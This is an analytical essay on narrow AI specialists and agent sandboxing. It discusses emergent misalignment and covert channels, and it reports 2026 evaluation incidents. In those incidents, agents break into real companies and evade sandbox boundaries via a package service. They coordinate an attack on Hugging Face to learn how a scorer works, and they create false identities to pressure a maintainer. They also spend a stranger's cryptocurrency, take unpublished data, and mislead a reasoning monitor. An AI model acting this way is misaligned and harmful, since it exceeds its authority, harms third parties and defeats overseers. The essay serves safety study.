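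Forty networks trained on an equal mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one. Of these, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, and most of those 27 needed no more than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the hard task, and none of them learned it within two billion examples.

The hard task gives a network little feedback to learn from. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, and a network that has found fifteen of the right ones still does no better than guessing, because the last position can reverse the answer. An easy task depends on only four positions, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. A network that has learned the easy tasks can combine four of their answers, so it never has to find all sixteen positions at once. Michaud and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it fits their finding that networks with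 two hidden layers, which can compute the answer in two stages, learned the hard task much faster than networks with one.

If real skills build on each other in this way, a developer who wants a model that is expert in one subject may have to teach it other subjects first. A model that designs medicines might need arithmetic, general chemistry and the ability to read a research paper, and some of that would be useful well outside medicine.

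Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is contrived and that nobody knows how strong the effect is in real subjects. A self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large collection of general text. So although the result gives a reason why training a narrow expert directly could fail even with unlimited examples of the right kind, it doesn't rule out narrow experts.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

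A developer could instead train a broad model and then remove whatever the job doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on networks that had learned two separate hard tasks, A and B, and the easy tasks that A and B build on. They removed the neurons that mattered least for A, then briefly trained the network on A again. This training was too short to teach a hard task from scratch, so any hard skill that recovered must have partly survived the removal.

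The network often recovered A, but it could often recover some of B too, even after the heaviest cuts that A could survive. The result depended on the random numbers that each network started with, and in some networks the cuts removed B completely. This is a problem for a safety measure, because a developer who tested B straight after the cuts might see a failing score and wrongly conclude that the skill had gone.

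A different training method worked better. Before cutting anything, the researchers trained the network on A while charging it for every neuron it used:

minimise L_A + λ Σ_g √( Σ θᵢ² )

Here L_A is the error on task A, λ sets the size of the penalty, and the inner sum adds up the squared strengths of all of neuron g's connections. A neuron adds to the penalty unless all its connections are zero, so training tends to shut down whole neurons that aren't needed for A. After training with this penalty, the researchers couldn't recover B, no matter how many neurons they removed.

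They then tested more natural data. For recognising handwritten even digits, removing parts of a general network produced smaller models from fewer examples than training a new network or training a small network to copy a large one. They tentatively found the same when specialising a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in Python code. But after some further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not identified a distinct set of Python neurons to keep.

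They also didn't test what these specialised models could still do outside their subjects, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Whether a model keeps its other abilities hardly matters for efficiency, since a good Python model is useful either way, but it is the main question for safety. A developer who wants to sell a Python assistant that can't help with poisons would learn from these experiments how to make the assistant small, but not whether it could still give that help.

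Another difficulty with making specialists this way is that somebody has to build the general model first. The specialist may be safer to distribute, but the general model still exists, and whoever holds it can use all of its abilities.

Michaud and colleagues think the long-term prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy the ones they want into a smaller model. If its ability comes from one general method of reasoning, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be difficult to make. A model that designs medicines would then be good at it because it could reason well, and it could reason about other subjects too.

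### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a model on a single subject can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models went on to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model made for programming.

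The comparison groups help explain it. The problem didn't appear in models trained on secure code, so extra training on code wasn't enough to cause it. It also didn't appear in models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The same flawed program could be written for a security class or given to an unsuspecting customer, but only the second kind of example made models behave badly on other subjects. This suggests the models learned something about how an assistant treats people, not just a way of writing code.

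The result matters for scope limits because training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own code, test it thoroughly on code and never discover that it now gives dangerous advice about medicines. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, the good behavior that earlier training produced. On that account, narrow training may be dangerous partly because it weakens this behavior.

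The finding applies less clearly to a model trained on only one subject. Betley's models could give toxic answers to general questions because they could already answer general questions. MegaSyn could not answer them at all, even if it were badly trained. Emergent misalignment is therefore a problem for general models used in narrow roles, which is how most companies now get a specialist model. It is also a reason to prefer models that were narrow from the start where those are good enough.

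### What a model can look up

The alternative is to keep a dangerous subject out of the training data. Mateusz suggests that a model for drug research doesn't need to learn about politics or society, knowledge that would help it manipulate people. This has an advantage over removing the subject after training, because a model that never learned a skill has no remnant of it to recover.

Drawing hard boundaries between subjects for safety will also make a system somewhat worse at its permitted work, because subjects overlap. Drexler points out that a system for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from training on mathematics, and one for translating the history of chemistry would benefit from training on both chemistry and general history. He expects developers to draw soft boundaries between subjects for efficiency, not to restrict what any part of the system can do.

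The larger problem is that training data limits only the model, while people use the model as part of a bigger system. Mateusz makes this distinction, and says that the abilities of the whole system determine its effects. A model may gain abilities when a developer connects it to tools, or lose some when a monitor watches its reasoning. Yet one of his examples, a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs, may search the internet as well as the scientific literature. Even if its designers left persuasion out of its training, it can find a guide to persuasion online.

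If a model has a search tool, leaving a subject out of its training probably gives more protection when the subject consists mainly of skill than when it consists mainly of facts. The model can follow a recipe it has never seen as soon as a search finds it, but if it has never practised persuasion, it may read a guide and still be clumsy. A strong general reasoner might partly make up for the missing practice. Removing the search tool would give more protection, but an assistant that can't read new research is much less useful in a laboratory.

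Mateusz also discusses a proposal to filter what comes out of a model instead of what goes in. Developers would train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian, which nobody has spoken for thousands of years. A second, less capable AI would translate its answers into English, but only if they concerned medical research. The scientific AI couldn't talk to people directly, and if it escaped, any Sumerian appearing on the internet would reveal the escape. Mateusz doesn't necessarily consider this a serious plan, but finds it useful as a provocation.

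A translator that checked only the subject would make it harder for the scientific AI to manipulate its users, but it might do nothing about the 40,000 molecules. It would pass on a list of candidate compounds with their predicted effects on the body, because such a list is medical research by any ordinary definition. To stop the list, the translator would have to judge what it was for, and the protection would then come from that judgement rather than from the restriction on subject.

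### Which subjects to forbid

Mateusz writes that the laboratory assistant needs to understand the research literature, plan searches for new drugs and design experiments. He says it should not be good at modelling human psychology or social life, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. He is stricter about a surgical robot, and considers any knowledge unrelated to surgery, biology or medicine probably undesirable, apart from the language it needs to talk to the human doctor.

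He forbids persuasion and computer engineering because they would help an AI escape human control, which is the harm he fears most. Someone more worried about poisoning would restrict chemistry instead of psychology. A company building a therapy chatbot would have to permit psychology, since a therapist needs to model a patient's mind. Whether a subject is safe depends on which harm the designers have in mind and what they want the system to do, so they have to settle both before removing anything.

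The decision is still easy for some subjects, since hardly anyone would object to a surgical robot that knew nothing about elections. Mateusz suggests that regulators could require developers in high-risk domains to state what their system must be unable to do and where its domain ends. Other people could then at least dispute those limits.

The decision is harder where the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge are the same, as they were for MegaSyn. There, Mateusz relies on outside review instead of the subject limit. He wants a trustworthy outsider, either a person or an automatic system that isn't an AI, to check every experiment the laboratory assistant proposes before it goes ahead. The reviewer would have to identify dangerous experiments and reject some that might have led to a cure.

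## Agents in test sandboxes

The reviewer Mateusz wants would have to judge every experiment his laboratory assistant proposes. A sandbox would make those judgements unnecessary. If a program has no route out of its computing environment, its owner can let it try anything, including acts that would be crimes elsewhere. Developers rely on this when they test how well AI agents can break into computers. In 2026 several developers discovered that agents in such tests had broken into real organisations' computers.

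A sandbox only limits an agent's effects, so an agent that could score higher by reaching the outside world still has a reason to look for a way out.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this difficulty long before there were capable agents to confine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a borrowed program from passing its user's data to anyone else. Suppose an accountant runs another firm's tax program on a shared computer. The program could save her clients' incomes in a file that the other firm can read, or encode them in the bill for its services. It could also encode them by alternating between heavy and light use of the processor, which a second program could detect by timing its own work. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

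A program can't leak anything if it is barred from calling any other program, but Lampson thought this rule impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative is to list every channel and control what goes through it, which leaves any channel missing from the list uncontrolled.

*The Evolved Radio* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes a physical version of the problem. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies and varies the most successful designs, to connect transistors on a real circuit board. The search favored circuits whose output oscillated. One successful circuit used the board's metal tracks as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, and amplified those signals instead of generating its own oscillation.

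A circuit diagram shows no input to the board from the rest of the laboratory, but the search tested real boards, on which any strip of metal can act as a weak aerial. The experimenters had based the boundary on a model of the device, and the search settled on a circuit that depended on a difference between the model and the real board, although it did not understand radio or intend to cheat. In this case a signal came in rather than going out, but a designer can just as easily overlook a signal in either direction.

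### An open connection that nobody knew about

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed the records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The model was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which it gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

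In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

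Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of records. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. Other developers' models also caused incidents in tests that Irregular ran. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), a Meta model hacked another company, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May.

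None of the Claude models had to break through a barrier, because the boundary was not where Anthropic and Irregular believed it was. Testing the connection beforehand could have revealed this. The false statement in the prompt may also have made the models less careful. One commenter on Cohen's draft about BoMAI had wondered whether a box needs to work if the agent inside believes it does. These runs suggest that the box does need to work, because an agent that mistakes the outside world for part of its box has no reason to avoid harming it.

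In July, Anthropic gave much the same explanation. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It has since withdrawn much of that interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown single outputs from the record, without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognize them as coming from real systems.

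Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

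### A permitted service that reached outside

Agents in OpenAI's sandboxed evaluations had no internet access and, in most cases, no approved way to contact each other. Because they sometimes needed extra software, OpenAI let them use a package service, an internal store of software that could itself go online to fetch more. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training discovered in May that they could use this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

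In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security staff blocked a known route to higher privileges, rebuilt the service and let the cyber evaluations resume. By the end of July 8, a day after the restart, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

Over the next few days, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95%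 of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

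The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they read about ExploitGym online and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

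In causal terms, the agents had a control incentive over the scorer, which the sandbox did not remove. The attack did not result from a misunderstanding about what they were allowed to do. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then carried on. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in, although some refused on ethical grounds.

The number of agents matters to anyone trying to test a sandbox. Suppose a flaw is so obscure that only one agent in 10,000 would find it. A developer who checks the sandbox with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of discovering the flaw. If the developer then launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

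1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

A message board makes this worse, because one agent's discovery is then available to all the others.

OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. One team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the July crash didn't know how significant these were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to start its own investigation.

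The count of agents is fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain. They had only six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

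### Scope without a wall

The *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a security exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. They did so without breaching any sandbox barrier, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do.

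In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody's vigilance and could easily have been different.

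Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate of about one run in five isn't a good estimate of how often the model would do such things independently, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

The testers took it for granted that the agents should leave real people alone, but AISI had not told the agents this, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended scope. In other runs, agents went outside that scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

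Anthropic thought in July that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorisation supports this. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI incident suggests that a clear instruction may not always be enough. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic reviewed the incident in October and found it very difficult to get the model to abandon the attack once it had begun, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

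Some of OpenAI's agents also disregarded rules they knew about. ExploitGym's instructions allowed each agent to use only one named weakness, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that restriction. A Romanian news report, Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, describes a case from June in which an agent used the web despite knowing that it must not. It kept developing its method after finding another way to answer, and even after finishing the task. By mid-October OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents. In one, an agent used money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed, after reasoning that the money was probably abandoned.

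The Associated Press reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for health statistics in June, and that others accessed public information on American government websites in unexpected ways. On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It said that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behavior. The AP doesn't report how often the model did things it wasn't allowed to do.

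An instruction about scope works only if training has produced an agent that follows it, so unlike a missing network connection, it isn't an effect limit. Developers look for impact measures and scope limits partly because they aren't sure training has produced such an agent.

### Is better isolation enough?

These incidents can be read as engineering faults that better engineering would fix. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In the blog post *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and places the weak point in ordinary infrastructure in three of them. OpenAI is building sandboxes with stronger isolation, designed so that breaking one part does not by itself give an agent internet access. AISI is now extending the finer network access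 controls from its other evaluations to its cyber exercises.

This reading fits Anthropic's incidents well, since the machines were wrongly believed to be disconnected and the fix was to disconnect them. It fits OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about. Staff repaired the package service without realising how the agents had been using it, and the repair lasted about a day. Extra layers should help more than further repairs, because they can work even if some flaws haven't been found. They still have to withstand agents that search for days and can share what they find.

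The other reading is that a useful agent needs channels to the outside, and that its effects will travel through them. OpenAI's agents had the package service because some tasks needed extra software, and AISI's had internet access for a similar reason. Each channel had a legitimate purpose, like the bill in Lampson's problem. An evaluator can often close such a channel, for example by giving agents a fixed copy of the software on a machine with no connections. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but the evaluator only needs a score back. An agent that maintains a company's website or negotiates with its suppliers can't be cut off like this, because the company is paying for its effects on the outside world.

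A small incident from the same month shows the difference. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was false, and the police never received it because it was marked as spam. Filling in forms on real websites was part of the assignment, so better isolation could have prevented the false tip only by also preventing the assigned work. To let the agent fill in some forms but not others, somebody would have to decide that a false murder tip matters more than a false entry in a customer survey.

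The engineering reading is therefore mostly right about closed tests, and the other reading is right about agents that work in the world. A closed boundary also requires less judgement, because designers can disconnect a machine without deciding which effects are harmful. Once they allow one channel, they have to decide what may pass through it. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Designers who set a deadline for an agent have to keep reassessing risk in a similar way, as would a regulator who capped its actions.

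### Tests and ordinary use

The evaluators wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so they had switched off some of the protections that customers' versions have. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic reports that the filters it uses on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. The agents also had explicit instructions to attack something, which few customers give.

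These figures don't give a rate for ordinary use. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably gave Claude neither an open connection nor a strong reason to look for one. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

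Some of the behavior also appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking. Financiarul describes an OpenAI model that was looking for data on hospital beds. When a government website blocked its request, the model kept trying until it got around the controls, then downloaded 24 years of records. Another model, asked to find public information, entered an organisation's internal system and took 147,451 rows of unpublished data without telling the evaluators.

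Most protections that make ordinary use safer are not scope limits. A filter that blocks cyberattacks must distinguish them from legitimate security work, so its designers first have to decide what counts as harm. Filters and monitors can also misclassify actions, while disconnecting a network cable requires no classification. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was a simulation.
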